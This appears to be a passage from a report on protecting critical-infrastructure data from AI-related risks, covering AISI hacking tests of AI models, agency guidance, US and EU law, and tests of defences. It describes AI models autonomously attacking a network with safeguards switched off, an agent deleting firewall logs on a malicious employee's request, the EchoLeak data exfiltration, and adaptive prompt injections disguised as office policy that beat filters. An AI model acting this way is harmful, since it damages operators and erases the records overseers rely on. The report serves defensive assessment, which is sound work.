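Twelve successes in a row are strong evidence of a high success rate in these conditions. If the true rate were below about 78%, such a run would happen less than one time in 20. The conditions differed from those at a real company in several ways, which Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets out:

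- AISI switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse to help with hacking.
- The network had automatic security controls, but no security team was watching or responding.
- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended, though no passwords.
- The network was smaller than most corporate ones, with no cloud systems or real users.

Because of the setup error, the test mostly measured what happens after an attacker has gained a foothold, not how easily one gets in. This is still relevant to operators, because attackers regularly gain a foothold through phishing and stolen passwords. The lack of defenders probably made success more likely. The median attack took more than 15 hours, which would give an alert security team time to notice it, but a small water utility may have nobody watching overnight. The network's small size could have helped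 the models by leaving less to search, or hindered them by offering fewer ways in.

The safeguards make the result a poor guide to what someone with an ordinary OpenAI account could do. They may matter less later, because anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without the provider's controls. The Decoder reports that open models were about seven months behind the leading closed ones on an earlier, easier AISI range. If the same gap applied to Zero Energy, which is uncertain, attackers could have an unrestricted model of similar ability by mid-2027.

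Zero Energy is an office network, like the one that holds the water utility's assistant and its diagrams, and success there does not show that a model could take over pumps. AISI has a separate range for industrial control systems, Cooling Tower. A version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. With so few attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

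The results can change the utility's earlier ranking. Suppose, again with invented figures, that its 1% estimate for ransomware came from a 10% chance that a capable attacker tries in a given year and a 10% chance that the attempt succeeds. If better models raise the chance of success to 80%, the yearly risk becomes 8%. If a security team stops half of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, the risk is still 4%, above the 3% at which ransomware ranks above the chatbot upload. AISI's test does not measure how likely an attempt is, but criminals have less reason to ignore small utilities when an attack costs a few hundred dollars in computing.

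### How quickly an estimate dates

AISI reported the first success on its small, weakly defended range in April 2026. It spent five months building another range, Zero Energy, and expected it to remain difficult for some time, but the Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every attempt, was released in July. An assessor who tested that model in the summer would have correctly recorded a success rate of zero, but by November that result would have badly understated the threat.

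Tests by the security company Irregular show a similar but less complete jump between the same two generations. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, success on the easy challenges in one set rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and on the hard ones from 17% to 39%. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category. These challenges involve real software and hardware, so the remaining failures suggest that Zero Energy's perfect score should not be read as a general success rate.

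In *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, its reply to the AISI results, the NCSC concludes that this progress changes the risk calculation for all organisations. Given this progress, the US sector assessments of January 2024 are very old, and DHS does not expect to finish correcting the method used to produce them until March 2027.

Better models can also lower the risk. AISI spent two weeks using several of them to search a test copy of its own research platform for configuration mistakes. It found and fixed several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. An operator that did the same could lower its chance of a successful attack, so two utilities with identical equipment may face quite different risks depending on whether the operator or an attacker searches the network first.

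## What official guidance and law ask of operators

Operators have to choose protections even though nobody can say how likely each kind of loss is. Government agencies have published a lot of advice on how to choose, nearly all of it voluntary. Binding law covers some of the data, mainly records that describe people or could help someone attack the power grid.

### Ten practices for AI data

The most detailed advice on data is *AI Data Security*, the May 2025 information sheet that the NSA wrote with five partner agencies. It attaches security tasks to the six stages into which NIST divides the life of an AI system:

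1. **Plan and design:** choose protections and think through likely attacks before collecting anything.
2. **Collect and process data:** encrypt the data, limit access and gather no more than the task needs.
3. **Build and use the model:** guard the training environment and protect the data from tampering.
4. **Verify and validate:** test the model for security flaws.
5. **Deploy and use:** control access strictly and watch for unusual behaviour.
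6. **Operate and monitor:** look for breaches, delete old data securely and plan for incidents.

New data or user feedback sends the system back to the fourth stage, and the NSA wants operators to guard that data and feedback as carefully as the original training data. If the water utility's technicians correct the maintenance model's predictions, their corrections need the same protection as the pump readings.

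The sheet then lists ten practices. The last two columns of the table interpret them for the water utility.

| Practice | Main protection | At the water utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Use reliable sources and track where data came from | Against corruption | Record which sensor produced each reading |
| 2. Verify integrity in storage and transit | Against corruption | Compare checksums before and after sending readings to the vendor |
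| 3. Sign each revision digitally | Against corruption | Show who changed the training data |
| 4. Use trusted computing infrastructure | Against exposure and corruption | Process readings in an isolated part of the vendor's machine |
| 5. Classify data and control access | Against exposure | Let only certain engineers open network diagrams |
| 6. Encrypt data | Against exposure | Make a stolen disk unreadable without the key |
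| 7. Store data on certified devices | Against exposure | Use encryption hardware that has passed official tests |
| 8. Use privacy-preserving techniques | Against exposure | Replace customers' names with invented ones before training |
| 9. Delete data securely | Against exposure | Erase old drives before anyone reuses them |
| 10. Keep reassessing the risks | General | Review the system when the vendor changes cloud provider |

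The fifth practice also covers an AI system's output, which the NSA says should generally have the same classification as its input. If the utility's office assistant uses a confidential network diagram to answer a question, the answer and its log entry are confidential too.

The sheet's opening definition of data security includes protection from unauthorised destruction, but none of its ten practices is to keep a backup. Encryption does not replace a backup, because ransomware can lock a file that its owner has already encrypted.

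### More on poisoning than on theft

About eleven pages follow the ten practices and cover the data supply chain, maliciously modified data, and data drift (a change in incoming data that gradually makes a model less accurate). Apart from the brief entry on privacy techniques, the only coverage of recovering training data from a finished model is one sentence and a footnote on model inversion.

Some public data sets are lists of web addresses rather than copies of the content, so an attacker can poison the data by buying an expired address on the list and replacing what is there. The NSA says that enough addresses for an effective attack often cost about $1,000, and in some cases as little as $60. It advises whoever compiles the list to publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the original content, so that users can discard any download that does not match.

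This matters to the company that trained the language model behind the utility's assistant. The pump model learns from the utility's own sensors, so nobody can poison it by buying a web address. The utility needs to know what a thief could learn from the model file, but the sheet offers little guidance on this. It suggests anonymisation, which protects customers but not a pumping schedule, because the schedule contains no names.

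The imbalance is easier to defend if operators treat the sheet as a supplement to ordinary security. The NSA states that AI data security depends on basic cybersecurity for every data set, and in the publicly documented thefts, attackers copied stored files instead of querying models. Access controls and encryption directly address that kind of theft.

However, protecting data against corruption can leave more of it for a thief to copy. The NSA recommends using an append-only database where feasible, which adds a new entry when a record changes and keeps the old one. If the vendor rescaled three years of pump readings, such a database would hold both the original and the rescaled versions. That would help the vendor recover from tampering, but an intruder could copy twice as much data. The NSA accepts that operators may need to delete data that is no longer relevant, but it does not explain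 how to weigh recovery from tampering against limiting theft.

### Control over data outside the plant

The December 2025 principles from CISA and its partners concern OT, so they apply more directly to the water utility. They tell operators to find out where vendors store the OT data used for training and to keep that data within the operator's control. The utility already falls short, because its readings are on the vendor's cloud servers. It could host the data itself and let the vendor train the model there, but that would probably cost more.

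The vendor's nationality matters as well as the location of its servers. CISA and its partners warn that a foreign company may have to follow its government's directions even against a customer's interests. That government could order the company to hand over the readings even if it stores them in a data centre near the utility. A contract cannot cancel such an order, so the operator has to consider the risk before choosing the vendor.

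The advice is to keep sensitive data away from AI models, especially those that outside parties host or control. Taken literally, this rules out much of what the office assistant does, since it sends network diagrams to an outside provider. As a compromise, the operator could let the assistant search manuals but not diagrams, which technicians would look up as they did before.

CISA and its partners also list what operators should settle with vendors:

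- which AI features a product contains and where their models run
- whether the vendor may train on the operator's data
- where the data stays, how it travels, and how the vendor encrypts and stores it
- whether the product can work on the operator's premises or without a constant internet connection
- when the operator can switch AI features on or off
- who is responsible for security in the cloud, including access, incident response and audits

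Switching a feature off stops further data from leaving but does not bring back readings the vendor already has. The list also leaves some important terms to the operator, such as how soon the vendor must report a breach and when it must delete the data after the contract ends. Prompts can pass through companies a customer has never heard of, so a utility would also want a say over subcontractors.

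### Pushing data out of the control network

CISA and its partners prefer that a utility send readings out to a vendor rather than let the vendor connect to the control network and fetch them. If the vendor can connect, someone who steals its login may be able to use the same connection to reach the pumps. In the preferred design, the utility's transfer server sends the readings in one-way transfers, with a holding area where the operator can audit what is leaving.

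Sending data out this way protects the control network, but an intruder at the vendor can still get the readings. The utility can limit the damage by sending less, and the agencies suggest passing on only the features or summaries that the AI system requires. Sending hourly averages instead of readings every minute would reduce the three-year archive from 630 million values to about 10.5 million. The averages would still reveal when the pumps usually run, and the model might miss a fault that shows up for only a few minutes.

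The agencies advise operators to log what data each person or machine sends to AI services. They also recommend data loss prevention software, which inspects prompts and outputs for sensitive content.

### Zero trust and backups

*Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), by CISA and four other US government bodies, adapts zero trust security to industrial equipment. Zero trust assumes an intruder is already inside the network and checks every request for access. The guide does not discuss AI, but it has the fullest advice on recovering from destructive attacks.

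CISA tells operators to back up system settings, application software with its licences, engineering logic and application data, and to test the backups regularly. A data historian may hold some engineering data but should not replace a dedicated backup. CISA also wants operators to keep specification sheets and printouts of control logic, which help engineers rebuild a system. Each of these records is another copy of information a saboteur would want. A printout in a locked cabinet adds little risk of theft, but a scan of it on the office network adds more.

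The guide is more selective about encryption than the NSA's sheet, which calls for it in storage, in transit and during processing. Inside a control network, encryption can slow time-sensitive equipment, and an expired certificate could halt it. CISA therefore prioritizes verifying that messages are genuine. Where encryption is necessary, it favors encrypting the addresses that reveal a command's purpose over constantly changing process values. Data entering or leaving the control network needs encryption, particularly on another company's lines. At the water utility, a pressure reading of 4.2 bar could travel unencrypted between a sensor and a controller at station 17, but would need encryption on its way to the vendor.

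### Limits on AI agents

The strictest advice concerns AI agents. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026) advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. The Australian cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) led the work, and CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May as joint guidance with agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK.

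One of its examples is an agent that installs software updates and can write to any file on a company's devices. A malicious employee asks it to apply a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it, even though the employee is not in the IT group that should give such orders.

To prevent this, the agencies recommend giving each agent only the permissions its task requires and checking them at every action, not just at start-up. They also recommend that important actions require a person's approval, that staff be able to reverse them, and that agents have no write access to logs. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database would not have met several of these recommendations.

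ASD's ACSC and its partners also recommend having a way to return an agent to an earlier version that behaved well. That would stop a faulty agent from deleting more of the utility's maintenance records, but the utility would need a backup to recover those already deleted.

### NIST's unfinished controls

NIST is preparing more specific guidance. In January it published an outline (NIST, 2026) that adapts its general catalogue of security controls to predictive AI, with predictive maintenance as one of two use cases. One control is meant to stop people from using the deployed system to extract the model's algorithms or training data. NIST suggests testing for this and notes that attackers extract more when they already know more, as the experiment on medical notes also showed.

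The control applies after deployment. The outline assumes that ordinary IT measures may be enough to prevent theft during training, which is reasonable only if the vendor has those measures in place. It also assumes that the organisation has already implemented NIST's "moderate" baseline, a set of nearly 300 controls and enhancements that includes system backups. The proposed additions for AI include differential privacy but no further backup measures.

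NIST planned to release a public draft by the end of June 2026 and to finish the series in 2027. The project's page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, lists no draft after the January outline. Its October update reports only a new name, adopted because an executive order of 29 September directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence".

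Two related projects are also incomplete. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) is a preliminary draft that applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI. NIST planned a fuller draft for 2026, but the project's page, *Cyber AI Profile*, lists the status as "Reviewing Comments". *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) describes plans for a separate profile on trustworthy AI for critical infrastructure, which is to take account of old equipment, scattered sites and limited resources.

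### What the advice leaves out

The table sorts the main recommendations by what an operator wants to protect and how it could lose it.

| Asset | Exposure | Destruction or lockout |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Encryption, access limits and secure deletion (NSA); control over storage and vendor use (CISA) | Nothing specific to AI; general backups of application data (CISA) |
| Model | Differential privacy (NSA); tests for extraction (NIST) | Empty |
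| Inference pipeline | Inspection of prompts and outputs (CISA); minimal permissions (ASD's ACSC) | Human approval, reversible actions, protected logs (ASD's ACSC) |

The empty cell in the table is for the loss of a trained model. Several of the documents mention restoring a known good state or an earlier version, which is only possible if a copy survives. None recommends or requires that operators keep an offline copy of the model together with what they would need to retrain it. The entry above that cell depends on a guide that does not discuss AI, so the team responsible for the model may never read the guide.

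This gap matters more now that ENCFORGE, the ransomware written for AI systems, has appeared. The water utility could close most of the gap by asking the vendor for regular copies of the model, the training data and the settings used to rescale readings, and keeping them offline. Those copies would also need protection from theft.

### Duties under US law

CISA and its partners state that their principles impose no requirements, so an operator's legal duties come from other rules. Few of these rules mention AI, because they generally apply to a type of information or incident, regardless of the software involved.

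| Rule | What it covers | First reporting deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Grid standards of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) | Information that could help someone attack grid control systems; incidents affecting those systems | One hour for the most serious incidents |
| Health privacy rules under HIPAA, a 1996 US law | Identifiable patient information | 60 days to tell patients |
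| Federal Trade Commission's Safeguards Rule | Customer information at lenders and other non-bank financial companies | 30 days if the breach affects at least 500 consumers |
| US banking regulators' incident rule | Incidents that seriously disrupt a bank | 36 hours |
| Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) | Substantial cyber incidents; ransom payments | 72 hours; 24 hours for payments |

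NERC's standard CIP-011 comes closest to protecting a facility's secrets rather than a person's. It requires grid companies to identify and protect information that someone could use to access or threaten their control systems. A device name alone does not count, but a network diagram can, so the standard takes account of what an attacker could learn by combining facts. If the diagram enters an AI assistant's search index, prompt or log, the company must still protect it there.

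A related standard, CIP-004, limits access to people who need it. Revisions to both standards in January 2024 made it easier for companies to keep such information in the cloud. The duties apply only to systems rated medium or high impact under NERC's criteria, so they don't cover many small facilities. The one-hour deadline applies to compromised control systems, so a leaked diagram alone would not normally trigger it.

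US health rules require hospitals to sign a contract with any supplier that handles patient records for them, including AI suppliers. An employee who uploads records to an unapproved chatbot bypasses that protection. The rules also require hospitals to have backup and disaster recovery plans in case data is destroyed. They do not settle when a model trained on patient records itself counts as patient information. The US health department proposed stricter security requirements in January 2025, but these are not binding unless the department finalizes them.

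The Safeguards Rule requires financial companies to choose suppliers that can protect customer information, bind them by contract to do so, and reassess them periodically. An AI company that analyses loan applications for a lender would count as a supplier.

CIRCIA could fill a large gap because it covers operators in every sector. Congress passed it in 2022, but its reporting deadlines don't apply until CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA's 2024 proposal would cover water systems that serve more than 3,300 people, and incidents in which an intruder gains access through a cloud provider or another supplier. CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for the final rule and moved its target to May 2026.

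The water utility otherwise has few federal duties for its technical data. A 2018 law requires water systems above the same size to assess the risks to their electronic systems every five years, but it sets no standard like CIP-011 for their diagrams.

### Duties under EU law

The EU's NIS2 directive goes further by protecting data whether or not it identifies anyone. It applies mainly to medium and large organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, water and health. Operators must manage access, suppliers and backups. After a significant incident, they have 24 hours to give an early warning, 72 hours to send a fuller notification and a month for a final report. The directive would cover the water utility if it were in the EU and large enough, and the theft of its pump readings could count as significant if it could cause serious disruption or financial loss. EU countries had until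 October 2024 to turn the directive into national law, and many were late, so the exact duties vary by country.

Few of the rules in the EU's AI Act concern ordinary data loss. The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic or in critical digital infrastructure. One example it gives is water pressure monitoring. A model that only helps to schedule pump maintenance might fall outside this category, and an assistant that looks up manuals almost certainly would.

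Under the EU AI Act, companies that supply high-risk systems must protect them from AI-specific attacks, including attacks on confidentiality where appropriate. Operators must follow the supplier's instructions and keep the system's logs for at least six months, which creates more data to guard. These duties were originally set to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest for high-risk systems in critical infrastructure.

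### Who pays when a vendor loses the data

An operator usually keeps its legal duties for data it shares with a vendor. A grid company remains answerable to NERC for protected information that a vendor holds, and NERC's standards do not bind the vendor. A hospital must still make sure patients are told about a breach at its contractor, although US regulators can fine the contractor too. Under EU data protection law, a person harmed by a breach can claim full compensation from either the operator or the vendor if both are responsible. The one that pays can then recover the other's share.

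These rules mostly protect people. If the maintenance vendor loses the utility's pump readings, which identify nobody, who pays depends largely on the contract. Software companies often limit their liability to about a year's fees. Suppose the utility pays $60,000 a year under such a contract and losing the readings costs it $2 million. It could recover at most $60,000 and would bear the other $1.94 million itself, unless the contract or local law lifts the limit, for example in cases of gross negligence.

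A utility could ask its vendor for a higher liability limit for lost data, or buy insurance. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to define legal accountability for AI agents in their policies. Such a policy makes clear who inside the utility must act, but it cannot oblige a vendor to pay.

The EU's new product liability directive covers software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It allows people to claim compensation for destroyed or corrupted data, except data they use professionally, so a household might benefit but a utility would not.

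### What a small utility can afford

A small utility could reasonably object that the agencies wrote their advice for much larger organisations. NIST's outline assumes hundreds of controls, and the guidance on agents recommends regular simulated attacks and continuous monitoring. CISA and its partners thank BP, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks, among other companies, for contributing to the OT principles. A utility with two IT staff could spend its whole budget following this advice without finishing, and neglect more useful work such as changing default passwords.

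The agencies acknowledge in places that cost can limit what operators do. The NSA notes that computing costs may limit the use of privacy-preserving techniques. CISA accepts in its zero-trust guide that monitoring every part of a network may be too expensive, and suggests covering the most important parts. A utility that cannot afford to test software updates itself can ask its vendors how they test them. Sheh and Stanley promise practical steps for organisations at any level of AI expertise, but that promise does not help a utility buying a system this year.

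The best advice in the official guidance is that an operator can decide not to use AI. CISA and its partners advise checking first whether an established technology would do the job, and ASD's ACSC suggests that some repetitive tasks could be dropped. A utility that inspects its 40 pumping stations on a fixed schedule has no AI maintenance model to protect. But it may also have more pump failures, so going without the model saves money only if the model's benefits would have been small.

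Some of the advice is also cheap to follow. Keeping network diagrams out of a chatbot and switching off AI features that nobody uses cost almost nothing. An offline copy of the pump history needs little more than a few drives and someone to test them. A small customer may have to accept whatever contract terms a large cloud company offers, even though asking for better ones seems equally cheap. Several utilities buying together would have a better chance of changing the terms.

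The water industry has resisted binding rules partly because of the cost. In March 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems. Three states and two water associations challenged the instruction in court, and the agency withdrew it that October. One of those associations, the American Water Works Association, supports an alternative modelled on the electricity grid's system, in which an industry-led body would write the standards under federal oversight. The requirements would vary with each utility's risk and resources.

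## How well the protective measures work when tested

The evidence that protective measures work is uneven. Researchers have run careful experiments on differential privacy and prompt-injection filters, which a small utility is unlikely to build for itself. Evidence for backups and access limits, which such a utility could introduce within weeks, comes mostly from incidents.

### Keeping records out of the training data

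A model cannot reveal a record it wasn't trained on. Minimisation, which means collecting and keeping only the data a task needs, also limits what a thief can copy from storage. The hard part is knowing which data the task needs. The water utility's vendor could train the pump model with and without a field, such as the technician's name, and drop the field if the predictions are as good without it. This takes one extra training run per field. The pressure readings have to stay because the model can't work without them.

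Masking replaces names and other identifiers with placeholders. In the medical-notes experiment, the most successful prompts contained a patient's name and date of birth, so masking both would probably have weakened the attack, but it would not have removed a rare combination of job, illness and family. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies to support the view that simple anonymisation is not enough. *Contrastive Learning for Privacy Enhancements in Industrial Internet of Things* (Liu, Machacy and Kuniyilh, 2026) describes a similar problem in factories, where patterns over time can reveal production schedules even if the data names nobody.

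Removing duplicates helps only with text that leaks because it is repeated. Of the revealing passages that the medical model reproduced, 62.5% did not appear in the patient's other notes, so removing duplicates would have left them in place.

Sensor readings repeat in the training data because the training windows overlap. If the vendor started a 120-hour window every 120 hours instead of every hour, each reading would enter training only once, but three years of data from one station would yield 219 windows instead of about 26,000. That might be too few to train a useful model.

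### Accuracy under differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change what someone can learn from a model. The usual training method computes a separate gradient for each record and shortens any gradient that exceeds a set limit to that limit. It then sums the gradients in a batch, adds random noise scaled to the limit, and updates the model with the average. Shortening the gradients keeps an unusual record from having a large effect, and the noise masks the remaining effect.

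The loss of accuracy varies widely between tasks. In the table, a lower epsilon means stronger privacy.

| Task | Epsilon | Score with differential privacy | Score without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting attacks on medical devices, three data sets | 3 | 97.2–98.5% | 1 to 2 points higher |
| Answering general-knowledge questions | 2 | 11.2% | 39.8% |
| Writing true statements about AI products | 16 | 33.8% | 37.7% |
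| Writing true statements about AI products | 8 | 31.6% | 37.7% |

The first row comes from *FedMamba-IoMT*, a study of federated intrusion detection. Accuracy stayed above 95% at an epsilon of 1, but a score that weighted rare and common types of attack equally fell more sharply. Training also took 32% longer. Accuracy could also mislead the water utility, because pump failures are rare. If one reading in 100 came before a failure, a model that never predicted failure would be 99% accurate.

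The general-knowledge scores are for Google's VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained with differential privacy, and Gemma 3 1B. The comparison probably exaggerates how much differential privacy lowers the scores, since Gemma 3 also has a newer design and training recipe. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that the model showed no detectable memorisation when prompted with about a million samples of its training text, whereas every version of Gemma without differential privacy showed some.

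VaultGemma's differential privacy guarantee covers passages of 1,024 tokens and treats each copy of a repeated passage as a separate passage. Some documents could enter the training mixture up to seven times. By group privacy, a passage that appeared seven times would have an epsilon of 14 rather than 2, a weaker guarantee, so removing duplicates also strengthens differential privacy.

Noise has less effect when it is added to an average over a large batch. Google trained VaultGemma with batches of about 518,000 passages. With a batch of 1,000, the same noise would be about 500 times larger relative to the average. A utility with 60 recorded pump failures cannot use batches as large as Google's.

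Ramesh and colleagues tested fine-tuning, which is closer to what a utility might do with its AI office assistant. They trained GPT-J, an older model with six billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles and checked the accuracy of the statements it then wrote. Before fine-tuning, 32.9% of its statements about AI products were correct, and training with differential privacy at an epsilon of 8 brought no measurable gain. The privately trained models also made up false details instead of leaving gaps. They learned a fact only if it recurred several times, so they are poorly suited to manuals, which may state a valve's pressure limit only once.

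Some models stop working altogether under differential privacy. *Evaluating Differential Privacy Against Membership Inference in Federated Learning* (2026) describes a genomics challenge run by NIST. With an epsilon of 10, the model failed to learn, and its accuracy was between 16% and 47%. With an epsilon of 200, accuracy was mostly 83 to 85%, and the attack's accuracy fell by about 28%, to 38%. An epsilon of 200 gives almost no mathematical guarantee, so this protection might not hold against a better attack. In *Federated Learning for Financial Forecasting* (2025), strong noise made share-price predictions little better than guesses.

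Mohammadi, Vejdanihemmat and colleagues (2026), in *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, reviewed 74 studies and concluded, more favourably, that models can remain clinically acceptable at moderate privacy levels. This may not apply to the water utility, because it has only 40 stations, while hospitals have many patients, each a natural unit to protect.

Operators also have little to guide their choice of epsilon. *Practical Implications of Implementing Local Differential Privacy for Smart grids* (2025) found values from 0.1 to 6 in the literature and no standard way to judge the protection they give. A quoted value may cover only part of the training. *IntraShuffler* (2026), which tests load forecasts for households in London and elsewhere, sets epsilon separately for each round. If these values are simply added, 50 rounds at an epsilon of 1 give a total of up to 50. The utility's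 pumping schedule would remain visible whatever value the vendor chose per reading.

### Synthetic electricity customers

A utility can train a model, called a generator, to learn the patterns in real records and produce invented ones, then share only the invented records. Catarino, Melo and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Evaluating Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs in Synthetic Smart Grid Data*, using data from a London electricity company's trial of variable prices. They described each of 1,117 households by 24 features, such as the share of electricity it used at peak times, and used a classifier to predict which households would shift their use when prices changed.

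The table covers three types of generator. Random guessing scores 0.5 on the membership test. The reconstruction score measures how well an attacker can predict a household's average consumption from its other features. A score of 1 means the attacker can predict it as well as they could with the real data.

| Training data | Classifier's score | Membership test | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
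| Real households | 67.5% | 0.65 | 1 |
| Synthetic, diffusion model | 88.2% | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| Synthetic, CTGAN | 82.5% | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| Synthetic, WGAN | 50.7% | 0.62 | 0.62 |

Synthetic data should not produce a score 20 points higher than the real data it imitates. Catarino and colleagues appear to have split each synthetic data set into a training part and a test part, so the 88.2% measures how well a classifier predicts synthetic households and doesn't establish that it would work on real ones. They also derived the correct answers from the features themselves, because nobody had recorded which households would respond.

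The privacy gains were also modest. Membership attacks worked almost as well on synthetic data as on real data, though they were weak on both. CTGAN's data resisted reconstruction because it had lost the link between average consumption and the other features, so an analyst who needed that link could not have found it either. Synthetic pump data good enough to train a maintenance model would have to reproduce the usual running hours, which the utility wants to hide.

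### Federated learning with masked updates

In federated learning, secure aggregation hides each site's update from the server by masking it with a random number that cancels out in the total. Suppose one utility's update is 3, another's is 5, and the two agree on the random number 100. The first adds it and sends 103, the second subtracts it and sends −95, and the server adds the two to get the correct total of 8.

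*SecFD-FL* (2026) applies this method to forecasts of demand at electric-vehicle chargers and tests it by running the same reconstruction attack on masked and unmasked updates. An attack on a single masked update should fail because the mask makes the update look random. The total of the updates is a better target because the server receives it unmasked, and it reveals more when few sites take part.

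Masking updates also requires partners, because a utility that trains alone has no one to share masks with. A group of utilities would need common software and compatible sensor data. The water utility's vendor already holds the raw readings, so masking updates would protect nothing until the vendor deleted those readings.

### Passwords, query limits and encryption

Access control has the best evidence from an actual attack on operators. At the Polish wind and solar farms, attackers got in through firewalls that had no second login check, but they could not wipe the computers whose password they failed to guess. The theft of the Drift tokens suggests another precaution, giving each connected program access only to the records it needs. These measures take staff time, and they fail when an attacker takes over an account with legitimate access.

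Query limits slow down anyone who copies data by asking the system for it. Copying the utility's document store takes 1,000 questions, so a limit of 50 a day would stretch the copying to 20 days and give someone time to notice. The limit does little against a thief who wants only one diagram or one patient's diagnosis.

Encryption takes little processor time on an ordinary server. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) measured a single processor core encrypting 13.9 gigabytes a second. If each of the utility's 630 million readings takes up 16 bytes, that core could encrypt all three years of readings in less than a second. Small controllers are much slower, and Liu and colleagues warn that heavy encryption can delay industrial control, though they give no measurements. Disk encryption does not stop someone who logs in with a stolen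 password, because the system decrypts the files for them.

### Confidential computing and a 50-euro circuit board

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, but a processor has to decrypt data to work on it. Confidential computing keeps the data encrypted in the computer's memory and decrypts it only inside the chip, with keys that the cloud company's software cannot read. The chip also signs an attestation, a statement of which software it is running. The utility's assistant could check the attestation before sending a network diagram. An intruder who took over the cloud company's host software should then see only encrypted memory.

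Asad and Grunseid, who work at a confidential computing company, measured how much the protection reduced performance on Nvidia B200 processors. With well-configured software, language models handled 1 to 3% less work. With unsuitable settings, the loss rose to between 30 and 40%. Training performance fell by 10 to 13%. If the unprotected service cost the utility $1,000 a month, a 3% loss would add about $31 and a 40% loss about $667. They did not test whether the protection could withstand an attack.

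In 2025, two research groups broke hardware protections for data in server memory. Both used small circuit boards called interposers, which fit between the processor and its memory. KU Leuven reports that its researchers and colleagues at Birmingham built one for less than 50 euros. Their attack, Battering RAM, redirects memory addresses to reach protected data on Intel and AMD servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues describe TEE.fail in *Poster*, an attack on newer servers with equipment that costs less than $1,000.

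TEE.fail exploits the fact that servers always encrypt the same value at the same memory address into the same encrypted text. An attacker who watches the memory can therefore build a dictionary that matches encrypted text to known values, and use it to work out a secret key piece by piece. Chuang and colleagues extracted the key that signs Intel's attestations. With it, they could run an AI service on an unprotected machine and still pass the attestation checks, including Nvidia's, so even a customer who checked carefully would have wrongly concluded that the machine was protected.

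Both attacks require someone to open the server, which limits them to people such as data-centre staff, thieves or a government with access to the building. Chip makers exclude physical attacks from their security guarantees. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no mitigation. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon server processors and Xeon 6 among the platforms the research covers. A fix would need new hardware, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes waiting for it as unrealistic. In the meantime, Chuang and colleagues suggest that customers verify where a machine is or accept only processors known to be in secure buildings.

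Attackers don't always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts a root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors. Confidential computing still makes it harder for a remote intruder at a large cloud company to steal the water utility's data, but it is weak protection against a small hosting company that the utility has reason to distrust.

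### Limits on what the assistant can read and send

A permission check limits the assistant's search results to documents that the user is allowed to open. The check has to happen before the text reaches the language model, because a model that has received a confidential diagram may reveal part of it even when instructed not to. Most of the effort is maintenance, since the search index needs an up-to-date copy of the file server's permissions. If that copy is a week old, someone who lost access on Monday can still read the documents on Friday.

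Permission checks would not have stopped EchoLeak, because Copilot was using the employee's own access. Restricting outbound connections addresses that case. A firewall can block every address that isn't on an approved list, and the assistant can show links and images as plain text. The list should be short and exclude any service that forwards requests, like the one EchoLeak's discoverers used. This is less convenient for staff, and someone has to approve new addresses.

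If a utility runs the language model on its own machines, no outside provider holds its prompts, so a break-in like the three that Dragos detected would not expose them. But the utility must then protect a server of the kind that attackers sought out in the decoy studies, and a utility with two IT staff might do this less well than a large provider would. Nobody has published a comparison of the two risks for an operator.

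### Filters against an attacker who adapts

A prompt-injection filter examines text before an AI assistant uses it and blocks anything that looks like a planted instruction. Developers often test filters on a fixed collection of old attacks, but a real attacker can change the wording until an attack gets through.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested twelve defences against attackers who adapt. Their software wrote an attack, then repeatedly revised it based on how the defence responded. The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of the four filters and 71% of the time against the fourth, PIGuard. Defences that only reworded the prompt did no better. When untrusted text was marked, or the user's request was repeated after it, fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time.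 Against one model trained to resist prompt injection, the success rate was 2% for fixed attacks and 96% for adaptive ones.

More than 500 people tried to beat the defences in an online contest. On a selected set of cases, the contestants together succeeded in every case, while the search software succeeded in 69%. Many successful texts looked like routine office rules. One was written as a company policy requiring the assistant to delete a tracking file whenever it moved a meeting. A filter strict enough to block this text would also block genuine instructions from colleagues.

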